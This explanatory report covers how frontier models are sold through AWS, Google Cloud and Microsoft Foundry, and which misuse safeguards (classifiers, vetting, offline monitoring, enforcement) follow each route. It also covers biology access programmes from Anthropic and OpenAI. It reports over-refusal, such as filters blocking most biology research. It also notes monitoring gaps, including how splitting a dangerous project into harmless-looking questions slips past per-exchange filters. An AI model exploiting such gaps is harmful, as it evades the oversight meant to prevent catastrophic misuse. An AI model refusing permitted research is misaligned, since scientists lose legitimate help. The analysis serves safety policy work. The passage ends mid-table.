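# Frontier AI through third-party cloud platforms, and the safeguards that do not follow the model

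## How cloud platforms sell access to frontier models, and where safeguards sit

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The companies that train them, known as developers, usually sell access directly, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Many customers instead buy access to the same models from a cloud provider, through Amazon Bedrock (part of Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Google Cloud, or Microsoft Foundry (part of Microsoft's Azure cloud).

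Developers guard their strongest models against misuse, such as requests that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Some of that protection is built into the model. The rest depends on someone knowing who the customer is, keeping a record of their requests and being able to cut off their access. When a cloud provider runs the service, it may take over those jobs, or nobody may do them.

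Most of the detail below is about Anthropic's Claude models because, in late 2026, customers could buy them through every route discussed here, including two competing routes on AWS.

### Running a model, and why customers want a cloud to do it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To get an answer from it, an operator loads the weights onto specialised processors, feeds in the customer's text (the prompt), computes a reply piece by piece and sends it back. Engineers call this inference. Google Cloud describes inference as the hardest layer to control, because prompts, answers and everything in between pass through the systems that serve the model. Whoever operates those systems can read the text, filter it, keep a copy or refuse the next request, and everyone else depends on what the operator passes on.

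Companies buy models through a cloud mostly for administrative reasons. A large company already has a contract with Microsoft or Amazon, and a new supplier means another round of legal and security review. Anthropic tells Azure customers that Claude works with their current agreements and billing, needs no separate vendor approval and counts towards the spending they have already committed to Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes the same benefits for Google's customers, including a single invoice.

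Security approvals matter more to hospitals and governments. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a current model, Anthropic obtained clearance for Claude in Bedrock to be used in American government work, under the FedRAMP High standard and two Defense Department levels. Some customers also care about protecting trade secrets. Benchling, which sells research software to life scientists, runs its AI assistants on Claude in Bedrock. In a case study that Anthropic published, Benchling said customers trust the assistants more because the models stay inside the AWS environment that already holds their molecules and data.

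Data location is the last big reason, and it can rule out a route. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, and quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbade using Anthropic's models on Foundry for that reason.

### Four routes to the same model

First-party access means using the developer's own apps or programming interface. In a developer-operated service on a cloud, the customer buys access with a cloud account, but the developer still runs the model. In a cloud-operated service, the cloud provider runs the model. An intermediary platform, such as Benchling's, passes its own users' requests to a model through any of these routes.

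Customers can easily confuse the middle two routes because both appear on the same cloud bill. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* compares them for Amazon's cloud. The table below uses that comparison, as it stood on 13 November 2026, for the two AWS products and adds the other two routes.

| Route | Who runs the model | Whose terms the customer accepts | Who processes prompts and answers | Who sets usage limits |
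|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party access (Claude API) | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Developer-operated service on a cloud (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic | Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, plus the AWS customer agreement | Anthropic; AWS handles billing and identity data | Anthropic |
| Cloud-operated service (Claude in Amazon Bedrock) | AWS | AWS's, with Anthropic's usage policy behind them | AWS | AWS |
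| Intermediary platform (Benchling) | The operator of the route underneath, here AWS | The platform's | The platform, then the operator underneath | The platform for each user; the operator for the platform as a whole |

On Claude Platform on AWS, the customer signs in with AWS credentials and pays through AWS Marketplace, but requests go to infrastructure that Anthropic manages. Signing up creates an Anthropic account, which the documentation calls an organisation. The customer provides their name, type of entity, country and intended use on the sign-up form. Bedrock requires no such account. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* (25 November 2026), Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure on which Bedrock runs Claude. AWS explains that in each region its Bedrock team owns a separate deployment account for each developer's models, which the developer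 cannot enter.

The contract column omits an older set of terms for Claude on Bedrock, in circulation by January 2025, that bound the customer directly to Anthropic from first use. In its current documentation, Anthropic assumes that a customer who has only used Bedrock may never have accepted its standard commercial terms. Anthropic's usage rules still apply to that customer. AWS advises public-sector buyers to check the developer's acceptable-use policy before building anything, and says the developer can grant exceptions to some restrictions.

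AWS does not set Bedrock's usage limits entirely on its own. A customer starts with two million input tokens (fragments of words) a minute and can ask for up to five million "without additional Anthropic approval". Higher limits presumably need Anthropic's approval.

The company that sells a model through its cloud does not always operate it. Google sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. For the Google-managed version, Google operates the service, sends the invoices, sets the quotas and governs the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* (10 November 2026). Microsoft Foundry customers choose between "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", which determines only whose machines run the model. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference and processes the data even when the machines are in Azure,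 and Tech Wire Asia (2026) found that Microsoft's documentation lists Anthropic as both seller and operator.

In July, InfoQ took Microsoft's documentation to mean that text flagged by automatic safeguards could leave Azure for Anthropic to review. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* (26 November 2026) says instead that flagged text stays in storage on Azure, and that only data without prompts or answers, such as classifier scores and identifiers, goes to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic reviews the flagged text in both accounts.

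Some customers' reasons for buying through a cloud also lead them to the routes where the developer sees least. Anthropic directs organisations to Bedrock if they need FedRAMP High, readiness for HIPAA (the American law on health records) or AWS as their sole data processor. Claude Platform on AWS offers no HIPAA programme. In November 2026 Bedrock and the Google-managed service could keep inference within the European Union, while Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry offered only US or global inference. A hospital group or a European drug company may well therefore use a cloud-operated service for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

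### Five layers of safeguard

Trained refusals are the only safeguard inside the model's weights. During training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, and this behavior is copied with the weights, whoever runs them. Trained refusals don't rely on records or a customer list, so they can't take into account anything outside the conversation. Anyone can claim to work on vaccines, and the model can't check whether it's true.

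Anthropic's product range shows how much protection lies outside a model's weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved customers. The two share an underlying model, as the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains, and differ in the safeguards around it.

One such safeguard is the real-time classifier, an automated filter that checks requests or answers as they pass and can block or reroute them. It has to run on the operator's systems and be maintained. In August 2026, Anthropic described this maintenance for Claude Fable 5. It had released the model with a deliberately broad biology filter, because waiting for a finer one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's "constitution", the rules for which requests to stop. Engineers have to balance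 false positives, which block harmless science, against false negatives, which let dangerous requests through, and the filter must also withstand people who try to trick it. The filter does not come with the model, so on a cloud-operated service someone has to install it and every later revision.

Someone evidently runs a filter on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (European documentation site, 17 October 2026) refers to "classifier-flagged traffic" for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but does not name the company that runs the filter. What happens after a block varies by platform. On its own interface, Anthropic offers an automatic fallback that reroutes a blocked request to a less capable model. The November documentation lists this feature as unsupported on the Bedrock endpoint it describes, on the Google-managed service and on Foundry, so customers there have to write the rerouting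 into their own software. Anthropic operates the service on Foundry, which shows that the feature can be missing even where Anthropic runs the model.

A buyer also cannot count on the cloud provider to add its own filter. In June 2026, Microsoft told customers to configure content safety themselves because Foundry applied no built-in content filtering to Claude models at deployment.

A gated access programme, which gives vetted users a more capable model or lighter safeguards, depends on customer vetting. Vetting requires a verified identity and an account to attach the approval to, and that account belongs to one route to the model. For example, signing up for Claude Platform on AWS always creates a new organisation, even for an existing Anthropic customer, and neither keys nor settings carry over. For its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic requires customers of Claude Platform on AWS, Google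 Cloud and Foundry to link their cloud accounts before they apply. It sets an extra condition for Bedrock customers and offers only two kinds of access through intermediary platforms. Who decides on access can also vary. According to Microsoft's June page, access to an earlier Mythos model was solely at Anthropic's discretion, whereas Amazon sets the access criteria for each Claude model on Bedrock.

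A person can split a dangerous project into questions that each look like coursework, and a filter that judges one exchange at a time will not detect the project. Offline monitoring, the later review of stored requests and answers, is meant to catch this kind of misuse. It requires storage, permission to read the stored records, and staff or software to review them. Zero data retention, under which nobody stores requests and answers after processing, therefore makes offline monitoring impossible. Where records do exist, the operator keeps them. AWS holds those for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock and does not share them with the developer. Anthropic recommends that customers on the cloud routes keep about 30 days of logs themselves, which helps an honest company find an employee who misuses the model but does little when the company itself is responsible for the misuse.

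In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a possible way to avoid the conflict. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a planned system of automated monitoring, would keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls.

Enforcement covers warning a customer, suspending an account and withdrawing a model from sale. Warnings require a working contact and suspensions require control over the account, and on Bedrock AWS has both. It writes to the email address on the AWS account to ask about suspicious use, and may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or fails to answer. Anthropic can't suspend that access itself. A model also has to be withdrawn from each channel separately, and restored the same way. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in the summer of 2026 after a period of restrictions, DIGIT reported that Anthropic's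 own subscribers had a date for its return, while customers of the three clouds were told they would get it "as quickly as possible".

### One question from a vaccine laboratory

Suppose a vaccine laboratory has applied to a gated access programme for biology, and Anthropic has checked its credentials and approved its first-party account. One of the laboratory's virologists has a question about how a virus behaves. The question involves dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also help someone cause harm, and it falls close to the biology classifier's threshold. She sends it to Claude Fable 5.1 by each of the four routes. The intermediary platform in this case runs on Anthropic's own interface.

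The laboratory, the approval and the question are invented. Table entries marked "assumed" are part of the illustration or inferred from it. The other entries are based on the companies' documentation from October and November 2026.

| Layer | First-party access | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Intermediary platform on the Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Act (assumed) | Act (assumed) | Act (assumed) | Act (assumed) |
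| Real-time classifier | Acts, with a lighter setting for the approved account (assumed) | Acts at full strength until the approval covers the new organisation (assumed) | Acts; full strength for this laboratory (assumed) | Acts at the platform's general setting (assumed) |
| Fallback after a block | Anthropic can reroute automatically | Anthropic can reroute automatically | The laboratory's own software must reroute | The platform chooses whether to switch on rerouting (assumed) |
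| Customer vetting | Anthropic knows and has approved the laboratory (assumed) | Anthropic has a name, country and stated use | AWS applies its own criteria; no Anthropic account needed | Anthropic knows the platform, and the laboratory only if the platform identifies it |
| Offline monitoring | Anthropic, unless zero data retention applies | Anthropic, unless zero data retention applies | AWS, unless zero data retention applies | Anthropic, across all the platform's users together (assumed) |
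| Enforcement | Anthropic (assumed) | Anthropic, with AWS in control of sign-in | AWS | The platform against the laboratory, Anthropic against the platform (assumed) |
| Who would see a warning sign | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | The platform, if it looks (assumed); Anthropic, perhaps without the laboratory's name |

Safeguards can mistakenly block an honest virologist's legitimate question. Her approval gets her an answer by the first route, but she may get a refusal or a weaker model's reply to the same question by the other three, because the approval is attached to an account she isn't using. If her laboratory handles patient data and needs HIPAA readiness, Anthropic would advise her to use Bedrock from the start.

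Suppose someone steals her credentials and sends forty such questions over a month, each going a little further than the last. With first-party access, Anthropic has both the sequence of questions and the laboratory's application on record, so a reviewer can compare the work the laboratory described with the questions now coming from its account. On Bedrock, an AWS reviewer may read the flagged questions, but Anthropic holds the application and never sees the questions. The June 2026 version of AWS's abuse-detection page allowed AWS to share classifier metrics, but no text, with developers. The October version omits that sentence. Either company could still contact the other, but the standard arrangement doesn't require it.

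Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a partial remedy for the intermediary route. The feature, in testing as of 19 November 2026, lets a platform register each end customer and attach that customer's identifier to every request. A profile can also carry "trust grants", each with a status of active, pending or rejected, and the platform can send the customer a link to enrol in a programme. With this in place, Anthropic could identify the laboratory's forty questions in the platform's traffic, and could in principle act against one user without shutting out the rest. But the platform supplies the details in a profile, including the country and account status, and Anthropic does not verify them, so profiles from a careless platform would be unreliable.

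All of that assumes the platform runs on a service Anthropic operates, but Benchling's assistants run on Bedrock, which AWS operates. If a laboratory used a platform built that way, the platform would have the laboratory's name in its customer list, AWS would see only unnamed traffic within the platform's account, and Anthropic would most likely see nothing. AWS's terms make the platform responsible for what its end users type, so the laboratory software company that runs the platform would be the first company expected to notice the forty questions.

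## Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

The virologist in the example above needs special approval because Anthropic sells Claude Fable with a filter that stops most biology research. The Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic's gated access programme for biologists, offers both lighter filters and Claude Mythos.

### Why Fable passes biology questions to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, and promised a broader access programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes programmers and office workers who never ask about biology. The figure must have been far higher for biologists, because Anthropic's deliberately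 broad first filter blocked almost all biology queries. AI researchers objected at once, as pharmaphorum reported in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

When the biology classifier blocks a request, the fallback model answers instead. This was Claude Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 by August. A scientist whose request is blocked still gets help, but from a model that Anthropic considers less useful to someone planning harm.

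Anthropic gave its reasons in August. It said Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and give practical support on others. In its own assessments, the company found that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person couldn't find anywhere else. Anthropic also cited the 2026 threat assessment in which American intelligence agencies judged that several states probably run offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

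The harder problem is telling good work from bad. A company that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it wants to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Someone who wants a weapon can describe the work in the same terms as a vaccine maker, so the developer must either block both or find out who is asking. Anthropic blocked both in June, and over the summer it started working on finding out who is asking.

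### What the August update changed

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. After experts inside and outside the company had commented on the rewritten rules, Anthropic produced training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged dangerous material.

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It blocks the first two, and part of the third as a safety margin, because a filter set exactly at the edge of dual-use work would let some of that work through. The June filter blocked the whole margin and a good deal of harmless material beyond it. The August filter blocks less of the margin, so patients can ask about lab results, students can ask about cells, and doctors can get more help with clinical questions.

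In Anthropic's own tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, in The Next Web, described this as reopening biology on the company's top model, which was true for patients and students but much less so for researchers. If 85 of every 100 fallbacks came from members of the public and 15 from working virologists (an invented split), an update that helped every member of the public and no virologist would still cut fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic's description is close to that case, since virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the company said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

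Biology blocks fell again with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that there are about 40% fewer of these blocks than with Fable 5.1 and that the safeguards are just as robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and falls back to Opus 5 for them.

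Anthropic made the November measurement in its own apps (claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork) and the August one across its "product surfaces". Bedrock customers therefore can't tell from either figure how often the filter will stop their work. They do get the restricted model. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places that sell Fable 5.2.

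### Who gets in, and what a grant allows

Anthropic built the programme with the US government. By 27 August 2026 it had enrolled the first participants, and Anthropic told other biologists and chemists that they would stay limited to Opus-class models for now. In early September the programme was still by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic opened it in beta later that month.

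The programme is for organisations with professional life scientists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applications from those "pursuing beneficial applications" in biomedical research. Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Fable isn't included, but an approved laboratory doesn't need it, because Mythos is the same underlying model and, in version 5.2, costs the same per token. The inclusion of Opus and Sonnet implies that Anthropic's ordinary models have their own biology restrictions, which an unapproved laboratory will still face if it switches to them from Fable.

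The program offers two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a team, which must renew it every year. A high-risk grant covers one project and lasts six months at a time. Its name and shorter term suggest that it allows work that a standard grant does not, and that a reviewer reassesses the project twice a year.

An approved virologist should expect the "more permissive" safeguards to block fewer requests, but perhaps still some. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic describes the new programme as a refined set of safeguards, which it says it designed on Mythos 5.1 to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. By contrast, under an earlier safeguards plan, written for the internal standard it calls ASL-3, Anthropic let some users work with models whose output its real-time classifiers didn't restrict at all.

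The earlier plan also shows what Anthropic looks for when it exempts someone from a filter. Its staff manually checked whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. The biology programme seems likely to use similar checks. If it does, the legitimacy check will stop a lone impostor more easily than a state weapons programme, which can apply through a real institute with real scientists. The information security check matters because an exempt account is worth stealing. Anthropic can vet a laboratory when it applies, but only the laboratory can control who uses its account afterwards, so some of the responsibility for preventing misuse passes to the customer, whatever the contract says.

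When the real-time filter blocks less, Anthropic has to rely more on offline monitoring. Its earlier plan used powerful offline classifiers to find jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a safeguard. An approved biologist doesn't need a jailbreak for most dual-use questions, so the reviewer has to notice instead when a laboratory approved for vaccine work starts asking about something else. A grant for a single project makes this easier because it gives the reviewer a narrow description to compare with the traffic. This account of the reviewer's task is an inference, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that use of Mythos requires 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring.

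### Does a grant work on a cloud account?

According to a repost in the Chinese press, the programme didn't support third-party platforms at launch. The repost is a weak source for an important rule, and Anthropic's pages neither confirm the rule nor show that it has changed.

On its product page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic directs life scientists to the programme but doesn't name the platforms where a grant applies. The short form at Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* collects the names of interested organisations and has no terms about platforms either. In its announcement of 9 November, Anthropic calls its biology and cybersecurity programmes "recently expanded", which could mean more customers, more models or more platforms. As of November 2026, a laboratory on Bedrock can't assume that a biology grant would apply there, and would have to ask Anthropic before building anything that depends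 on one.

The phrase "third-party platforms" is also ambiguous. It certainly suggests Bedrock, but it may or may not include Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs itself.

### Following a grant from approval to expiry

Suppose Anthropic gives a laboratory a six-month grant on 1 October for one vaccine project, and the laboratory wants to do the work on Bedrock. Anthropic has published some of the relevant facts, such as its retention rule, and the companies' documentation describes which company runs which systems. It is an inference that these facts explain the exclusion.

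The first difficulty is identifying the approved users. Anthropic has approved a named project at a named laboratory, but Bedrock identifies its customers only by AWS account. A university may run many laboratories through one account, and attaching the approval to that account would relax the filter for all of them. Someone has to match the approval to the right account, and then to the right part of it. This is solvable, since Anthropic already links cloud accounts to approvals in its cybersecurity programme.

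The service must then apply the lighter filter to this customer and no one else. For Mythos that could be fairly simple, because the operator can keep a list of accounts allowed to call the model and put the lighter filter on the model itself. Opus and Sonnet are harder because ordinary customers use them too, so the service must look up each caller and choose a filter before it processes the request. Anthropic can do this on its own systems with its own customer records. On Bedrock, Amazon would need a current copy of the list and software that checks it on every request. If the list omits an approved laboratory, a scientist gets an annoying refusal. Keeping a laboratory whose grant has ended is more serious, because it can go on using a model with the biology filter turned down.

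Once the work begins, the 30-day retention rule helps Anthropic only if someone reviews the records against the approved project. If Amazon kept the Mythos records to itself, as it does those for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, Anthropic would have reduced the filtering for a customer whose use it could no longer monitor. Amazon's reviewers could review the records instead, but they would need the project description, enough knowledge of biology to understand it, and a rule for when to contact Anthropic.

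Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards might avoid this problem by monitoring records in the customer's own storage, but they weren't available when Anthropic wrote the Mythos 5.2 page. In the meantime, the company lets eligible cybersecurity customers who already have zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2, but mentions no such exception for life scientists. It doesn't explain the difference, though it may rely more heavily on stored records in biology, where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

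The contracts are also a problem, because the laboratory promises Anthropic that it will meet the grant's conditions but uses the service under Amazon's terms. Anthropic's general usage policy, which still applies there, doesn't limit a laboratory to one vaccine project. The laboratory and Anthropic could sign a separate agreement, but unless Amazon joined it, Amazon would be enforcing conditions it hadn't negotiated and perhaps hadn't seen.

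The grant runs out on 1 April. Anthropic can restore the normal filter that day on its own platform, but on Bedrock it would have to tell Amazon, and Amazon would have to act. Anthropic would also depend on Amazon for an urgent revocation on Bedrock in the middle of a project, when a delay of a few days would matter much more.

Of these obstacles, only the records look serious. Lawyers can write the missing contract terms, and engineers can build the account links and the customer list. But if Anthropic can't compare a laboratory's requests with its approved project, it loses the main check that remains after it relaxes the filter. This explanation fits Bedrock and Google's own managed version of Claude, but not Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry nearly as well, because Anthropic runs the model on both. If the launch rule excluded those two as well, the reason was probably that a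 small beta with a government partner is easier to run on one platform.

### What an excluded laboratory can still do

The most direct solution is to open an account with Anthropic and do only the sensitive work there. A drug company could keep patient records on Bedrock, under the approvals it already has, and send questions about protein structures to Mythos through Anthropic's own interface. It would need a second contract and security review, and its researchers would have to remember which questions to send where. A laboratory that has promised its partners zero data retention would have to get their consent to the 30-day rule or leave their projects out.

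A laboratory that can't do this can call an Opus model directly. Fable sends blocked biology questions to Opus 5 anyway, so the laboratory loses little by choosing Opus from the start, and it doesn't have to write its own fallback software. It can still use Fable for the programming, statistics and writing around the experiments. One of Anthropic's benchmarks suggests that much scientific work doesn't trigger the filter. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes gaps of this kind to tasks where Fable's safeguards activate.

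Claude Science, a research application that Anthropic launched on 30 June, is also open to excluded laboratories. It runs on existing models such as Opus 4.8 and needs no special model access, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) describes more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for genomics and other fields, and a record of how the application produced each result. Scientists can install it on their own computers or on a cluster. This gives them control over the application and its files, but the application still uses a remote Claude model with its usual safeguards.

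Money is less of an obstacle for academics. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 seats on a one-year plan for scientists, free at the standard level and $15 a month for five times the usage. The person who registers must lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution. Researchers of any kind can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Neither offer includes access to Mythos. A laboratory could also apply to OpenAI, which has its own restricted biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

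### Weighing the cost to research against the security case

How much a laboratory loses without a grant depends on the task. Anthropic tests its models on designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, and the previous Mythos scored 79.1%. So on this task an approved laboratory would do nearly as well with Opus 5.5 as with Mythos 5.2, and much of the value of a grant comes from the lighter filter. An unapproved laboratory can buy Opus 5.5, but the safeguards may block some of its work, and Anthropic gives no score for the model with them on.

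The choice of model matters more for broader research work. With safeguards on, Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, about 16 points below Fable 5.2. A biologist whose whole project falls inside the blocked area would have to use Opus 5.5. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results that Anthropic obtained with a mixture of Mythos and Opus models while it was blocking life-science research in its most capable model. An outside laboratory without special access couldn't have repeated the work that used Mythos.

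The arrangement is awkward because Anthropic decides which laboratories may use its best biology model and is also moving into drug research. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters in September that the company does physical experiments in its own facilities (Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*). He had said in June that it would take on early-stage drug work in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Nobody has shown that Anthropic favours its own projects, but a drug company that it turned down would have reason to ask how it made the decision.

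The security case rests on how bad the worst outcome could be. A false positive delays a scientist or leaves them with a worse answer, while a false negative could in principle contribute to an epidemic, which no later correction would undo. Anthropic accepted many false positives to avoid false negatives, which is reasonable if Fable offers abilities that people can't find elsewhere.

Outsiders have trouble checking that condition. In September Anthropic said it had found examples in which its systems could have been used towards biological weapons development, and Reuters noted that the claim met some scepticism. The filter also doesn't apply to some tools. *Silicon meets DNA*, in Hindustan Times, describes how Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two specialised genome models to design viruses that infect and kill the bacterium E. coli. The viruses themselves are no threat to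 people, but the work shows that a fairly small specialised model can design a working genome. The same article reports that the research organisation RAND believes no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI. RAND recommends several layers, including restricted access, screening of precursors and detection of misuse. On that view Fable's filter is worth having even though it leaves other routes open, and its strictness should depend on how well the other layers work.

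Whether a vetted laboratory should lose its grant because it buys through Bedrock is still an open question. Anthropic knows who the laboratory is and what it plans to do, so the general case for blocking strangers doesn't apply. The remaining risk is that an insider or a thief misuses the account while Anthropic can't see the requests. That risk justifies withholding high-risk grants until Anthropic and Amazon have agreed who reviews the records and who acts on them, but it is a weaker reason to refuse standard grants for long. There is no obvious reason to think that the hospitals and drug companies tied to cloud-operated services are more likely to misuse the model than a laboratory with a first-party account.

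## OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Trusted Access for Biology Research

OpenAI also relaxes its biology restrictions for organisations it has vetted, through two schemes. Trusted Access for Biology Research loosens the limits on the general-purpose models OpenAI sells to everyone. GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models for life scientists, with its own application.

It is uncertain whether an Anthropic biology grant works on a cloud account, but OpenAI's help page, as of 28 November 2026, lists the Rosalind models as unavailable through Amazon Bedrock. Yet by then Bedrock customers could buy GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, which has the same weights as the newest Rosalind model.

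### Lighter limits on the mainline models

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier scheme for select institutions that already had a service agreement with the company. Institutions requested an application from their account representative. Approved institutions could get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still blocked anything connected with weapons. OpenAI admitted that its standard safeguards caused "high friction" for some researchers.

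By 27 June 2026 OpenAI had posted an application form for Trusted Access for Biology Research on its website. Applicants must prove who they are, where they work and that they may act for their institution, and the research must fit the institution's mission, so a scientist without institutional backing has little chance of getting access. A virologist in Taiwan complains in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that OpenAI's model refuses virology questions from a personal account and that the university has no institutional account through which to apply.

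OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form includes a contract addendum that limits customers' use of the programme to the activities in their approved applications. These can range from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching, regulatory work and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means checking a biotech company before investing in it. If a laboratory's activities change, it must tell OpenAI in writing. Failure to do so is a material breach of both the addendum and the laboratory's main agreement with OpenAI.

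Much of the addendum concerns people inside the customer's organisation. The customer ticks the statements that apply to it and warrants that they will stay true while it is in the programme. The statements cover misconduct policies, anonymous reporting channels, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms.

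OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or demand more documents before it lets the customer continue. The customer also indemnifies OpenAI, which means that if someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party wins damages or costs from OpenAI as a result, the customer pays them. The clause isn't limited to use by the customer's own staff, so if a thief used a postdoc's password to plan an attack and a victim sued OpenAI, the laboratory might have to pay, including legal fees. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt.

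These terms give an honest institution strong reasons to look after its accounts. They are much less effective against an institution that lied on the form, since it won't report itself and may not care about being sued. For such institutions, OpenAI has to rely on its checks before approval and its monitoring afterwards.

### Rosalind from April to October 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for enterprise customers in the United States, with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as searching literature and designing protocols. The biggest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. OpenAI judged applicants on the public benefit of their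 research, their governance and their control over access. The application form used during the preview, OpenAI's *Request access*, told applicants to expect a government ID check.

In late May, OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes one track that sponsors outside developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and another for the US government and allied partners. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was using the model in its work to develop vaccines faster, including one for an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine.

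GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed on 3 June. OpenAI built it by training GPT-5.5 further on biology data, and its gains over that model were mostly modest. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that it scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% on genomics, against 20.4%. The gap was wider on a test of real laboratory protocols, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

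The larger change was that OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refused malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". It also states that OpenAI was not running the kind of automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models. Once a customer was approved, only the model's own refusals could block an unsafe answer, and OpenAI had to find any other misuse afterwards.

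Rosalind left preview on 11 September, and published prices took effect on 5 October. On 30 October OpenAI released the next version, which it calls GPT-Rosalind-6 in its technical documents and GPT-6 Rosalind Research on its help page. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), this version has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training data or tuning. OpenAI changed only the limits on what the model answers and who may use it.

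On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, Astra 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 1.8%. When OpenAI took each model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%. These two models have the same weights and therefore the same knowledge, so most of the gap probably comes from Astra refusing to answer.

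The two versions would pose different problems for a cloud provider. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's permissiveness is in its weights, so anyone with access to the model would get it. If GPT-Rosalind-6 really has Astra's weights unchanged, its looser limit must come from outside them, such as from the operator's instructions or filters around the model. A provider selling both Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 would then have to choose the limit for each caller, as with Anthropic's grants for Opus and Sonnet.

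### Approval for an organisation, a workspace, a user and a model

Most of the access rules come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the help page that excludes Bedrock. Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review.

| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
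|---|---|---|---|
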